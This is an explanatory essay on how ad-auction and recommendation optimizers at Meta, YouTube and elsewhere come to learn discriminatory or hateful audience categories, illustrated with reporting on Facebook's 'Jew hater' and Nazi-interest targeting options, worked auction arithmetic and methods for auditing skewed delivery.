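# Detecting harmful categories that deployed optimizers learn without anyone specifying them

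## What these categories are and how an ad reaches a person

Online advertising and recommendation systems sort people into groups to choose what each person sees, often without anyone having defined those groups. In 2017, the American news organisation ProPublica reported in *Facebook Enabled Advertisers to Reach 'Jew Haters'* that Facebook's self-service advertising tool listed "Jew hater" among its audiences. Software, rather than an employee, had created the category, most likely by collecting what users typed into their own profiles.

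An optimizer is a system that adjusts its choices to raise a measured quantity, such as clicks on an ad. It learns from records of people's past behavior, and it comes to treat some people alike and others differently wherever that raises that quantity. A learned category is a group of people or content that a system forms from data and acts on, whether or not it has a name.

Whether a category has a name matters a good deal to anyone trying to find it. A labelled category appears under a name, for instance in an advertiser's menu. Labelled categories include those that software names by a fairly simple rule. The Facebook entry was probably one of these, produced by a program that turned profile text into audiences, which would not have required training on clicks. A latent category exists only in a model's internal numbers, so it appears in no menu, and there may be no ordinary word for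 it.

Engineers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have described a controller that evens out the audiences of housing ads by adjusting the bid for some viewers (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*). Each time a housing ad might appear, the controller receives an embedding of the viewer, which is a list of numbers that another model has computed to summarise that person. It also receives the direction in which the ad's audience has tilted so far, by gender or by estimated race. It never receives the viewer's own gender or race, yet it brought audiences closer to the intended balance when Meta ran it on live ads. Since the embedding is the controller's only information about the viewer, it must already contain something that tracks gender and race, even though nothing in it is labelled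 as either.

These internal numbers are also transferred between models. *Meta's Generative Ads Model (GEM)* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a central model that predicts clicks and purchases across Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other apps, which 3.6 billion people use each day. Running GEM for every ad would take too much computation, so Meta transfers its internal representations to the models that serve ads in real time. A harmful grouping that formed in GEM could reach those models through this transfer.

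"Without anyone specifying them" means only that no one specified which people belong together. The models learned that grouping in training. Instagram tells its users, on a help page about ads, that its models learn "without being explicitly programmed", which fairly describes how they come to tell one viewer from another. But someone at the company decided that the system should predict and pursue clicks, installs or sales, and someone chose the data.

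People define other categories deliberately. When ProPublica downloaded more than 29,000 Facebook categories in 2016, one of them covered households with an estimated income between $100,000 and $125,000. A person chose that income range, though "estimated" implies that someone or something guessed which households fall inside it. In the same year, ProPublica bought an ad in Facebook's housing section and used the platform's own options to keep it from African-American, Hispanic and Asian-American users. A company knows that such deliberate options exist, so it can delete them or forbid their use. Learned categories are harder to remove or restrict. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes a search through the company's models for inputs to remove from housing, job and credit ads. One of the search criteria was a name suggesting a legally protected trait, which can't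 identify a learned grouping that has no name.

### From the advertiser's order to the screen

Suppose a haulage firm wants to hire drivers and buys an ad on Facebook. It writes a headline and text and picks an image, which together make up the creative, and it adds a link. It sets a budget and chooses an objective, which can be showings, clicks, or a later action such as a completed application. It then chooses whom to reach by selecting a location, age range or interests, by uploading a list of contacts, or by asking Facebook to find people who resemble those on a list.

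That last step is targeting, the advertiser's choice of who may see an ad. Delivery is the platform's choice of who, among those allowed, does see it. In the United States, Meta does not let job advertisers target by age or gender, and it requires any area they pick to have a radius of at least 15 miles, so the haulage firm's targeting must be broad. The audience that sees the ad may still be much narrower. Meta acknowledges in *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) that people's interests and activity could affect which demographic groups receive an ad even when the advertiser cannot target by demographic group.

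Meta has recently taken over some of the targeting that advertisers used to do. Its developer page *Advantage Targeting*, updated in June 2026, lists 21 goals, including clicks, app installs and store visits, for which Meta automatically turns on expansion beyond the interests or lookalike audience the advertiser selected. The advertiser's limits on location, age and gender still apply, as do exclusions. The trade publication PPC Land traces the wider move to automation to April 2021, when Apple removed most of the device identifiers that Meta had used to follow a person from an ad to a purchase. Meta began using models to infer that connection instead, and advertisers stopped specifying what Meta could infer better. As a result, more of the sorting now happens during delivery, using categories that Meta's models form and the advertiser never sees.

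### The auction

Whenever a space for an ad comes up on someone's screen, the platform runs an auction among the ads whose audience includes that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give Meta's rule as:

Total Value = Bid × Estimated Action Rate + Ad Quality

The ad with the highest total value wins the space. The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the action it wants. The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely this viewer is to take that action. Ad quality is a score for the ad itself.

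In an invented example, the haulage firm bids $2 for a click. The model predicts a 3% chance that one viewer will click and a 1% chance that another will, so the ad is worth 6 cents in the first auction and 2 cents in the second. A shoe shop's ad is worth 4 cents in both, and the two ads have equal quality scores. The first viewer sees the job ad and the second sees the shoe ad, although the firm asked to reach both people and the second might have clicked. Each auction has only one winner, so a difference in predicted click rates can decide whether a person sees the job ad at all. If the predicted rate tends to be higher for men than for women, thousands of such auctions will produce a mostly male audience, even though nobody at the firm or at Meta asked for one.

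Two of the three terms come from the platform's models. According to Meta, the estimated action rate is based on behaviour such as clicking ads, engaging with Pages and installing apps, while the quality score is based on how people respond to the ad (whether they hide it, for example) and on signs of low quality such as sensational wording. The platform usually sets the bid too, because most advertisers state a budget and let the platform bid for each viewer on their behalf. Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta's machine learning controls all three terms and that advertisers can see none of them. Meta also adjusts an ad's total value during the campaign, a process it calls pacing, so that the budget does not run out in the first few days.

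The published definitions have changed over time. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) quoted Facebook documents that defined the estimated action rate as how well an ad performed among users in general. The prediction about the individual viewer was then part of the third term, called "ad quality and relevance". By 2023 Meta defined the estimated action rate as one person's likelihood of acting. An outsider cannot tell whether the company changed the system or only its description of it. Under both definitions, the sum includes a prediction about the individual viewer, and a learned category can affect who sees which ads through that prediction.

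The winning ad then appears, and each appearance counts as one impression. Data on views, clicks and purchases goes back to the models, and Instagram says their predictions improve as this data accumulates. The advertiser also gets a report. When Ali and colleagues ran their ads, they could ask Facebook every two minutes for the number of impressions, different people reached and clicks, broken down by age, gender or location but not by race.

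### What an outsider can measure

An outsider has access to both ends of the process, because anyone with an account and some money can place an ad and read the report on who received it. Platforms supply that report because advertisers want to know what audience they paid for. Customers don't need the model's weights (the numbers set during training), and the platform has commercial reasons to keep them private. Advertisers also don't learn what the platform bid for each person.

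The report can reveal skew, a difference between the make-up of the audience an ad reached and that of a comparison audience. Skew is not wrong in itself, and few people would object to an ad for maternity clothes reaching mostly women. Meta's engineers call their measure of skew "variance" and calculate it by comparing an ad's delivery ratio with its eligible ratio. The delivery ratio is the share of the ad's impressions that went to a given group. The eligible ratio is that group's share of all ad impressions, from any advertiser, among the people whom the targeting allowed. People who use the app more therefore count for more in the baseline, so a difference between groups in time spent on the app does not register as skew. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two ratios across all groups. In an example from Imana and colleagues, the eligible ratios are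 50% men and 50% women, and the delivery ratios are 40% and 60%. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, which means that a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to restore the balance.

Meta counts impressions, whereas Ali and colleagues counted people reached, so a campaign that repeatedly shows the same ad to the same few women will look different on the two measures.

A proxy is an input correlated with a trait the system never received, so it can stand in for that trait. In the United States a ZIP code can serve as a proxy for race, so a model without a race field may still sort people by race to some extent. Auditors use proxies too. Facebook's reports gave location but not race, so Ali and colleagues used location as a proxy for race. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's race, to build an audience of white voters from one set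 of media regions and an equal number of Black voters from another. A viewer in Raleigh then counted as white and a viewer in Charlotte as Black. They built a second audience with the regions swapped to check that they were not simply measuring a difference between cities. The method is rough, and about a tenth of the deliveries fell outside the chosen regions, but that share stayed about the same whatever the ad was for. Meta has a similar gap in its own data, so it estimates race from surname and ZIP code.

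A single skewed ad proves little, because the auction changes by the hour as rival advertisers come and go and different people log in. A paired test controls for this by running two inputs at the same time and under the same conditions, with only one difference between them. For example, two job ads might have the same budget, target audience and starting time but different pictures. If the people who see them differ by more than chance would explain, the picture is the likely cause. Since the advertiser chose the same target audience for both ads, the sorting happened on the platform's side. Ali and colleagues were the first to demonstrate skewed delivery with paired tests, and Imana and colleagues later used them to compare the same ad with and without Meta's correction.

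Both studies were black-box audits, which use only a system's inputs and outputs. Most outside evaluations of AI models today have the same access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). A white-box audit also uses a model's weights, its internal activity or, in some definitions, its training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reserves "white-box" for access to the model itself and puts training data, code and internal test results under "outside-the-box" access. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) adopts this distinction.

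Any method for detecting harmful learned categories has to establish whether the category exists, whether the system acts on it, and whether it does harm. Evidence for one of these is easily mistaken for evidence of another. A hateful category name in a targeting menu shows that the category exists, but perhaps no ad has ever been delivered because of it. Similarly, a latent category that an auditor finds among a model's internal numbers may not affect what anyone sees. Skewed delivery is evidence that the system acts on a category, but it can have other causes. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, an advertiser with a small budget will reach mostly men even if the model predicts the same click rate for everyone. Harm depends on facts that delivery reports don't contain, such as what the ad offered and whether the people who missed it had another way to hear of the job or flat.

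## How an optimizer forms a harmful category

A harmful category can form in at least four ways. Software can copy it from text that users type, which is the only case where the category comes with a name. A click predictor can form it in training because the category makes its predictions more accurate. A tool that searches for similar people can extend it from a small group to a large one. Finally, the platform's deliveries can reinforce it by supplying the data for the next round of training.

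### Text that users type

In 2017, what users typed into their Facebook profiles for education, employment, field of study and job title fed the site's ad-targeting menu, according to the marketing trade publication MarTech. Some users had typed "NaziParty" as their employer. Facebook's advertising system collected such entries and automatically turned a phrase into a category, apparently once enough users had added it (Fortune, 2017). Advertisers could then select that category as they would a genuine employer.

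A rule that counts matching entries works well for "nurse" or "civil engineering", but it doesn't account for what a phrase means. Facebook attributed the offensive entries to a small percentage of people in a statement quoted in ProPublica's *Facebook Moves to Prevent Advertisers From Targeting Haters*, but a small percentage of Facebook's users is still a large number. Staff also could not easily have read every entry. Research cited in *Discrimination through optimization* found hundreds of thousands of free-form attributes on Facebook, alongside a little over 1,000 well-defined ones.

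### What a click predictor gains by grouping people

*Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta's ad-ranking model learns. Each training example contains information about a person and an ad, and a label for whether the person responded. The model looks up an embedding for the ad and for each item in the person's recent history. It multiplies pairs of embeddings to measure how well they match, passes the results through further layers, and outputs the probability that the person will respond. Training compares that probability with what the person did and slightly adjusts the embeddings and the layers' weights to reduce the error. The adjustments are similar for people whose histories lead to similar clicks, so the model comes to treat those people alike.

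The measure of error is cross-entropy. If the model predicted a probability p of a click, the error is −ln(p) when the person clicked and −ln(1 − p) when they did not. The average error is lowest when the predicted rate matches the real rate within every group that the model can tell apart. Separating people who click at different rates therefore reduces the error, whether or not anyone would approve of the grouping.

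Suppose that 1.2% of men and 1.0% of women would click the haulage firm's job ad. A model that predicts 1.1% for everyone is right on average. If it predicts the two rates separately, its cross-entropy on this ad falls by about 0.08%. Zheng and colleagues write that Meta's ad-ranking teams consider an improvement of more than 0.02% significant. Meta applies that standard to its ads as a whole, and most ads may have a smaller gap than this one. Still, an engineer who saw such an improvement would have a good reason to keep the new model, and could not tell from the number what the model had learned.

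The auction then magnifies the difference. Let the firm bid $1 per click, and ignore ad quality. Showing the ad to a man is worth 1.2 cents in the auction, and showing it to a woman is worth 1.0 cents. The value needed to win depends on which other ads are competing, so assume that it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.9 and 1.3 cents. The ad's chances of winning are:

Men: (1.2 − 0.9) ÷ 0.4 = 75%

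Women: (1.0 − 0.9) ÷ 0.4 = 25%

If equal numbers of men and women are online, the audience is 75% male, so a difference of two clicks per thousand showings has become a ratio of three to one. The competing values lie close together, so a small advantage decides many auctions. If the value needed to win ranged from 0 to 2.2 cents instead, the same predictions would make the audience only 55% male. An outsider therefore can't infer the size of the difference in the model's predictions from the size of the skew without knowing about the competition.

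The predictions in this example are perfectly accurate. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, list three main causes of skewed delivery: predicted relevance, competition for particular viewers, and real differences between groups in how often they engage. They point out that where engagement differs, forcing equal delivery would make the system perform worse even if its predictions were perfect. So a company can't expect harmful groupings to disappear as its models improve, because a better predictor will find more of the differences that exist, including those the company wants it to ignore.

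### Deleting gender and keeping a proxy

If Meta deletes the gender field, the model can still learn part of the gender difference in click rates through a proxy. Suppose the model receives data on an interest that 80% of men and 20% of women have, and that the interest is related to clicking only through gender. Among people with the interest, 80% are men, so their average click rate is 0.8 × 1.2% + 0.2 × 1.0% = 1.16%. Among people without it, the rate is 1.04%. A model trained to predict clicks will learn these two rates.

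The ad now wins 65% of auctions for people with the interest and 35% for everyone else. Since 80% of men and 20% of women have the interest, the ad wins 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 35% = 59% of men's auctions and 41% of women's. With equal numbers of men and women, the audience is 59% male. Deleting the field has removed much of the skew, but training still rewards the division because it lowers the cross-entropy by about 0.03%.

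More proxies bring the skew back, because together they identify gender more reliably than any one of them does. In this example there is an exact relationship:

Male share of the audience = 25% + 50% × M

M is the average probability of being male that the remaining inputs imply for the men. If the inputs contain no information about gender, M is 50% and the audience is half male. If they identify gender with certainty, M is 100% and the audience is 75% male, as it was before anyone deleted the gender field. One proxy gives an M of 68%. Adding a second that is equally strong, and unrelated to the first among people of the same gender, makes the audience 63% male. Five such proxies make it 70% male, and ten make it 74%. Overlapping proxies add less, since a second interest adds little information if nearly everyone who has it also has the first.

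Ten is a small number for these systems. Zheng and colleagues describe user histories that cover up to three months and draw on more than a billion distinct items. Li and colleagues report that Meta's central ad model, GEM, receives long records of what people have viewed and clicked, and attributes such as age and location. Deleting every input correlated with gender would leave very little to predict with.

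Real proxies are also harder to judge than the one in the example, because they often predict clicks in their own right. Someone who watches videos about lorries may well be more interested in a driving job than the average person of the same gender. If most people who watch those videos are men, watching them is both a fair sign of interest and a proxy for gender. The model can predict clicks directly from the videos without first inferring anyone's gender, and the group it favours will be mostly male but won't match the category "men" exactly. Searching the model for a "gender" variable might then find nothing, even though the audience was heavily skewed.

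### A skewed audience with no learned category

Prices can produce a similar audience on their own. Suppose the model predicts a click rate of 1.1% for everyone, so the firm's ad is worth 1.1 cents in every auction. Other advertisers are keener to reach women, so the value needed to win ranges from 1.0 to 1.4 cents in women's auctions and from 0.9 to 1.3 cents in men's. The ad wins (1.1 − 0.9) ÷ 0.4 = 50% of men's auctions and (1.1 − 1.0) ÷ 0.4 = 25% of women's. The audience is about 67% male, even though the model predicts the same click rate for men and women.

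Lambrecht and Tucker proposed this explanation for a real campaign. Their ads about careers in science and technology were meant to be gender-neutral but went mostly to men. Corpus and Koenecke attribute the result to competition that made women more expensive to reach. *Discrimination through optimization* reports that women in the campaign clicked at higher rates than men, so accurate click predictions would have pushed delivery towards women. Price is therefore a much more plausible cause than a learned preference for showing the ad to men.

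Both causes can operate in the same auction and compound each other. If the model predicts 1.2% for men and 1.0% for women, and auctions to reach women also cost 0.1 cents more, the ad never wins one.

A paired test of two different ads can tell the two explanations apart more reliably than changing the bid. At $1.30 per click, the ad wins every auction under either explanation, and the audience is half male. In the paired test, if women cost more to reach and the model predicts equal click rates, both audiences will lean male. If one audience leans male and the other leans female, price alone can't explain the difference.

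A price difference may itself come from a model. If a model predicts that women will buy more shoes, the shoe shop's ad will be worth more in auctions to show ads to women, and the haulage firm will have to pay more to reach them. In that case a model did learn the category, but for the shoe shop's ad rather than the haulage firm's.

### Extending a seed group

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool finds people who resemble a seed group supplied by an advertiser. The seed can be the advertiser's existing contacts or website visitors recorded by a tracking pixel (a small piece of code on the site). Facebook identifies what members of the seed have in common and builds a new audience of people who share those qualities, without the advertiser having to specify them. Google and Pinterest have offered similar tools.

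Suppose that the haulage firm uses everyone who clicked its first ad as the seed. The auction gave that ad a 75% male audience, and men click slightly more often, so 78% of the seed group are men. If the ad had reached men and women equally, the figure would have been 55%. Suppose also that the similarity tool can't use gender and relies on the single proxy from before. About 67% of the seed group have that interest, compared with 50% of people in general, so the tool treats it as something the seed group has in common. If it selects only people with the interest, the new audience is 80% male before any auction takes place.

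When the firm advertises to this new audience, the delivery model sorts people again. If it can still distinguish men from women, the ad will again win 75% of the men's auctions and 25% of the women's, and 92% of the people it reaches will be men. This disparity began with a difference of two clicks per thousand. Each step followed a sensible commercial rule, and nobody at the firm expressed a preference for men.

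A similarity tool can do the same when its seed group is already a harmful category, such as people who responded to a fraudulent investment scheme. It would look for whatever those people had in common, which might be age, loneliness, recent financial trouble, or a mixture with no ordinary name. The resulting audience would be a learned category of people likely to fall for the scheme.

### When delivery supplies the training data

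A model can learn how often people click an ad only from the people who saw it, which lets some mistakes persist. Suppose men and women each have a 1.1% chance of clicking the job ad, and the platform begins by showing it to 1,000 of each. It should get about 11 clicks from each group, but it could easily get 12 from men and 10 from women by chance. A model that used those counts without adjustment would predict click rates of 1.2% for men and 1.0% for women, and the next audience would be 75% male.

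That mistake should fade, because the ad still reaches some women and their clicks will gradually correct the estimate. But suppose only eight women click. (The chance of eight or fewer is a little under one in four.) The model now predicts 0.8%, so the ad is worth 0.8 cents in a woman's auction, which is less than the lowest winning value. The ad never reaches another woman, so no new data arrives to correct the estimate. Mistakes last when they keep an ad away from people. If the model had overestimated the rate for men, the ad would have kept reaching them and their clicks would soon have corrected the error.

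Real platforms pool data from many ads to estimate each ad's click rate, which protects a new ad from this kind of bad luck. But if ads for earlier driving jobs went mostly to men, the estimate for a new driving job starts from that skewed record. *Discrimination through optimization* found that delivery was already skewed at the very start of an ad's run, before viewers' responses could have caused it.

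The loop can also change what people do. A woman who never sees ads for driving jobs never clicks on one, so her history contains no sign that she might be interested. From that history, the model predicts a low chance of a click. Over time she may stop thinking of driving as a job for her, which would make the prediction accurate. Comparing the model's predictions with her behaviour would then reveal no error.

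Current systems close this loop quickly. Meta trains GEM continuously on new data. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that YouTube adapted to recommend videos. It learns from the videos that users clicked and trains on about 250 million examples a day. *TokenMinds* (Liu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes another YouTube model, which learns to predict what each person will watch over the next 24 hours. YouTube's ranking models use its output to help choose what that person sees, so the model later learns partly from viewing it helped to cause. Liu and colleagues say that the feedback loop is stronger for short videos, because people browse them continuously without clicking to start each one.

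A feedback loop doesn't have to narrow what a platform shows overall. He et al. counted how many different videos made up 95% of a system's recommendations. Their model's count was 2.6 times that of YouTube's older system for long videos and 13 times for short ones. This is good evidence that these systems don't inevitably converge on a few popular items. It is weaker evidence about what any one person sees, because that person could still get a very narrow selection from a much wider catalogue.

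### Categories without names

Until recently, a recommendation system typically gave every item an arbitrary number, such as "movie #4200" (Li, Salah and colleagues, 2026, *IDs That Mean Something*). The number carries no information, so the model has to learn about each item separately. This works badly for ads, because most are gone before the model can learn much about them individually. In the Meta data that Zheng and colleagues studied, half of all ads disappeared within six days, and the least-shown 94% together received only a quarter of impressions.

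Many companies now use semantic IDs, which are short sequences of learned codes that similar items share. To make one, a model first converts an ad's text, images or video into an embedding. A second model, called a residual quantizer, has several lists of reference points, or codebooks. It finds the point in the first codebook closest to the embedding, records that point's position in the list as the first code, and subtracts the point from the embedding. It then finds the closest match for the remainder in the second codebook, and so on.

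The procedure is easier to follow with a single number in place of an embedding. If an ad's content is represented by 7.3 and the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10, the closest entry is 5. That is the second entry, so the first code is 2, and the remainder is 2.3. If the second codebook contains −2, 0 and 2, the closest entry is 2, which is third, so the second code is 3 and the remainder is 0.3. An ad at 7.1 would get the same two codes, and only a third codebook could separate the two ads. An ad at 1.0 would get a different first code, 1, because its closest entry in the first codebook is 0.

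Zheng and colleagues illustrate the result with an ad whose first code might cover food, whose first two codes might cover pizza, and whose first three might cover pizza ads in English. The system stores only numbers, not these names. Training determines where the reference points lie, and a group of ads needn't match any category that people have named. Meta's production version uses six codebooks of 2,048 entries each, and the ranking model has roughly 50 million rows of learned numbers to represent the beginnings of these sequences. By comparison, ProPublica's list has about 29,000 named categories.

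When the semantic IDs of several ads begin with the same codes, the model applies what it learns about who clicks one ad to the others. Zheng and colleagues found that this sharing barely changed predictions for the most popular ads and improved them most for ads the model had never seen in training. Predictions for a small employer's first job ad are therefore likely to depend heavily on who clicked the ads that share its codes. The groupings also correspond to behaviour. When the researchers replaced an ad with another that had the same initial codes, users clicked less often, but the drop was smaller when the ads shared more codes.

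Codes can reflect audiences as well as content. He et al. train their codes so that videos people often watch together receive similar ones. When they removed that part of the training, the share of test videos that their model placed among its top ten suggestions fell from 14.4% to 12.6%, so there is a clear incentive to keep it. But two videos on different subjects can then move closer together because the same people watch both, so the categories partly group viewers as well as videos.

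The representation of people has changed in a similar way. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a model that condenses thousands of a person's past actions into an embedding, which Meta stores and reuses. The model receives no information about any particular ad, so if the embedding separates people along some harmful line, that separation is available whenever Meta ranks an ad for them. The same system also learns which combinations of inputs matter. Engineers used to build many of those combinations by hand, which left a written record of them.

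TokenMinds describes each person with both an embedding and a set of codes. The codes are the beginnings of semantic IDs for videos that the person seems likely to watch soon. The model's input also includes what people type into YouTube's search box, in sequence with what they watch. On Facebook in 2017, typed text became a menu entry that a journalist could find, but in TokenMinds it affects a person's codes and embedding, which no advertiser or journalist can browse in a menu. Liu and colleagues considered having a language model describe each user in ordinary words, but they argue that such profiles often fail to capture the order and pattern of what people do. When they published, YouTube had been using TokenMinds for all of its traffic for more than nine months.

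These methods have spread beyond Meta and Google. Li, Salah and colleagues also cite a deployment at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, and *Semantic IDs for Recommender Systems at Snapchat* (2026) reports launches in several production models. In online shopping, *One Hierarchy, Two Systems* (2026) treats the beginnings of product codes as shared "concept units" and adds up each shopper's behaviour within them. At YouTube, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens are All You Need*, replaced individual video identifiers with semantic IDs in the model that ranks the homepage. Overall performance stayed level, and click rates for fresh videos rose by about 0.6% to 1.1% on their measures. The researchers note that a set of codebooks usually stays in use for months or years. A harmful grouping built into one could therefore outlast many of the videos that produced it.

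A company could try to name these categories. He et al. trained their model on codes paired with video titles or topics, and it could then generate text from a code. That might give a reviewer a readable description of each group of videos. However, the description would say what the videos are about, and the harm may lie in who watches them. A code labelled "healthy recipes" could cover a set of videos that people with eating disorders tend to watch.

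## Categories found in advertisers' menus

In 2017, ProPublica's reporters followed up a tip and found the "Jew hater" category in Facebook's ad-buying tool, which listed its audience as 2,274 people. Facebook would not sell an ad aimed at so few people. Its software suggested adding "Second Amendment" (the part of the US Constitution that protects gun ownership), which would have raised the audience to 119,000.

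The reporters ignored the suggestion and looked for more entries like the first. When they typed "jew h", the tool offered "How to burn Jews" (two people) and "History of 'why jews ruin the world'" (one person). Typing "Hitler" brought up "Hitler did nothing wrong" (15 people). Facebook listed all three as fields of study. The reporters added the SS (3,194 people) and the Nazi Party (2,449), which the menu listed as employers, but still fell short of the minimum audience. They reached it only by adding people interested in the far-right National Democratic Party of Germany (194,600).

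The only obstacle was the size of the audience. Once it was large enough, a message in the tool called the selection "great!", Oremus and Carey report in the Slate article *Facebook Let Advertisers Target “Jew-Haters.” It Doesn’t End There*. Facebook approved the ad, which promoted an unrelated news article, within 15 minutes. It also approved two more that combined "Jew hater" with other terms. The three ads cost $30 in total, reached 5,897 people and drew 101 clicks.

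The purchase proved that an advertiser could use the categories, but it is much weaker evidence that the ads reached people who hate Jews. If the groups didn't overlap, people interested in the German party made up 96% of the first ad's potential audience, so most of the people who saw it may have come from that group.

None of the roughly 29,000 categories that ProPublica downloaded in 2016 was anti-Semitic. Either Facebook's software added the anti-Semitic categories later or the download missed them. A Facebook spokesman didn't answer when the reporters asked which.

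Facebook removed the categories after the reporters' enquiry and said their use was "not common or widespread". Slate then found others, including "Kill Muslim Radicals" and "Ku-Klux-Klan". In response, Facebook withdrew all targeting based on what people had typed about their education or employer until it had better checks, ProPublica reported in a follow-up. The company also said campaigns using the hateful categories had reached very few people, but it did not name the advertisers.

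### Did an algorithm make them?

Facebook disputed ProPublica's report that an algorithm had created the categories. In a statement published in CBS News's *Facebook allowed advertisements to target "Jew haters," report says*, the company agreed that the names may have come from users' profiles but said "there's no algorithm involved".

That is literally wrong, because even a program that only copies profile text into a menu runs an algorithm. Facebook presumably meant that no model had inferred anyone's opinions, and the category names support that. A field of study called "History of 'why jews ruin the world'", with one member, is hard to explain unless somebody typed it.

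The "Second Amendment" suggestion needs a different explanation, because nobody types into a profile that support for gun rights goes with hatred of Jews. The reporters presumed, probably correctly, that Facebook's system had found a correlation between the two groups, but they saw the suggestion only once and had nothing to compare it with. If they had entered a small, harmless category, such as a rare occupation, and got "Second Amendment" again, the more likely explanation would have been that the tool suggested popular American interests to any advertiser whose audience was too small.

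CBS News described this step differently, reporting that Facebook automatically suggested "Nazi Party" and "German Schutzstaffel". The reporters who used the tool wrote only that they added those two. Their account deserves more weight because it is firsthand.

Facebook's software seems to have done more than copy. On the approval screens, "Jew hater" appeared under a Polish word for anti-Semitism, so some part of the system had connected the phrase with a broader topic in another language. A translation table or a list of synonyms could have made that connection as easily as a trained model.

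A year later, after the news site The Intercept found a category called "white genocide conspiracy theory", Facebook stressed that this case differed from ProPublica's because an algorithm, not users, had created the category, according to the BBC's *Facebook sorry for 'white supremacist ad'*.

### Audiences built from activity

In 2018, The Intercept found that Facebook let advertisers target people interested in "white genocide conspiracy theory", an audience Facebook put at 168,000. The theory holds that outside forces want to exterminate white people. Days earlier, a gunman had killed 11 people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh, and prosecutors believed the theory might have motivated him. The Intercept named its ad campaign "White Supremacy - Test" and reported that an employee in Facebook's advertising department manually approved it. Facebook deleted the category and apologised when the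 reporters got in touch.

The 168,000 people whom advertisers could target for an interest in the "white genocide conspiracy theory" did not necessarily believe it, as the BBC pointed out. Facebook's description covered anyone who had expressed an interest in the theory or liked related pages, which could include people who study or oppose it. According to Privacy International's *Facebook allows advertisers to target "white genocide conspiracy theory"*, about 157,000 of the 168,000 were outside the United States, mostly in Africa and Asia, and some may have been bots.

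Facebook's tool also suggested adding "South Africa" and The Daily Caller, a conservative American website, to the audience. Gizmodo, a technology news site, explained that people who promote the theory often cite false reports of a genocide of white farmers in South Africa. Neither suggestion shares a word with the category's name, so the tool can't have found them by matching text. It had some record of which topics go together, most likely from users' behaviour. These suggestions are better evidence of a learned association than the single suggestion in 2017.

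Facebook confirmed to Gizmodo that the category had passed the company's review that August, the same month Facebook removed 5,000 other targeting options. Software and people both took part in such reviews, and a person made the final decision on each new interest. So software proposed this category and someone at Facebook accepted it, even though its name made its meaning plain.

In 2019 a musician in Los Angeles who was trying to advertise a concert typed "black metal" into Facebook's advertising tool, which suggested "National Socialist black metal". He told the Los Angeles Times, and a reporter there looked for similar categories. *Facebook decided which users are interested in Nazis* (2019) reported that advertisers could reach people interested in Heinrich Himmler (nearly 95,000), Josef Mengele (117,150), and Joseph Goebbels or Mussolini's National Fascist Party (more than a million).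 The newspaper spent $25 on test ads, which 4,153 people saw within 24 hours.

The musician's suggestion may have been just text completion, since the words he typed are part of the category's name. The newspaper's test with Skrewdriver, a neo-Nazi band, is harder to explain that way. Only 2,120 users counted as fans, so Facebook asked for a larger audience and recommended "Thor Steinar", a clothing brand associated with neo-Nazis. Later suggestions included "Nationalism", the German word for refugees, and "NPD Group". NPD Group is a large American market research firm, but its name also resembles the initials of the far-right party in ProPublica's test. Facebook said it had checked and found that the people in this audience were interested in the research firm. If so, an advertiser who read the entry as an audience of German extremists would have been mistaken.

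Facebook told the newspaper that it had generated these audiences automatically from activity such as liking or commenting on ads and joining groups, but gave no further detail. A later statement, quoted by Angie Waller of the news organisation The Markup, adds liking pages and clicking ads. Membership of the audiences was therefore based on behaviour, and it kept changing. Mengele's audience grew by almost 10,000, to 127,010, while the newspaper was reporting the story. The source of the names is less clear. "Josef Mengele" could easily be an entry in a general list of topics, in which case the software only had to work out who belonged under it.

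The largest of these audiences was people interested in "pseudoscience". The Markup's *Want to Find a Misinformed Public?* (2020) found that Facebook was offering advertisers more than 78 million of them in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The Markup's reporters bought a Facebook ad and an Instagram ad aimed at this audience. Facebook approved both, then removed the category two days after they asked about it.

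The list that ProPublica downloaded in 2016 already included "Pseudoscience", as well as "Vaccine controversies", "Chemtrail conspiracy theory" and "New World Order (conspiracy theory)". The last three were gone from the menu by 2020. A complete list is therefore of limited help unless someone judges every entry. "Pseudoscience" is hard to judge because a publisher of books that debunk quack cures would want to reach much the same people as a seller of the cures.

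### Who used the categories

Facebook had records of which advertisers had chosen each audience, and it consistently described this use as rare or harmless. It told Gizmodo that advertisers had mostly used the "white genocide" category "reasonably", citing a university lecture on conspiracy culture as an example. It told the Los Angeles Times that the options related to Nazis had seen little use and that the few ads had linked to historical material. Both statements are plausible. A Holocaust documentary, for example, might well seek viewers interested in Himmler. But Facebook did not publish the records, so nobody outside the company could check.

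The reporting in 2020 came closer to showing a category in use. One of the reporters saw a Facebook ad for a hat that supposedly protected the wearer's head from mobile phone radiation. Facebook explained that the hat's maker, Lambs, wanted to reach people who Facebook thought were interested in pseudoscience. Lambs' chief executive told The Markup that the company had never selected that category and that Facebook had done so independently. If he was right, Facebook itself had matched a doubtful health product to people it had marked as receptive to doubtful claims, but he had a commercial reason to deny choosing the label. The reporter had recently been looking through conspiracy groups for work, which may be why "pseudoscience" appeared among their interests.

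X, formerly Twitter, keeps a public repository that shows the keywords used to target each ad, whereas Meta discloses only basic demographics. AI Forensics, a European research group, used the repository to examine ads that major companies ran between September 2023 and May 2025. In *When Personal Becomes Profitable* (2025), it reports that Dell had targeted people by interest in specific medicines, sexual orientation and faith, and that the oil company TotalEnergies had excluded people interested in Green politicians. Nine organisations, listed in EDRi's *Civil society files joint DSA complaint against X* (2025), then filed a complaint under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which forbids ads based on profiling with sensitive personal data.

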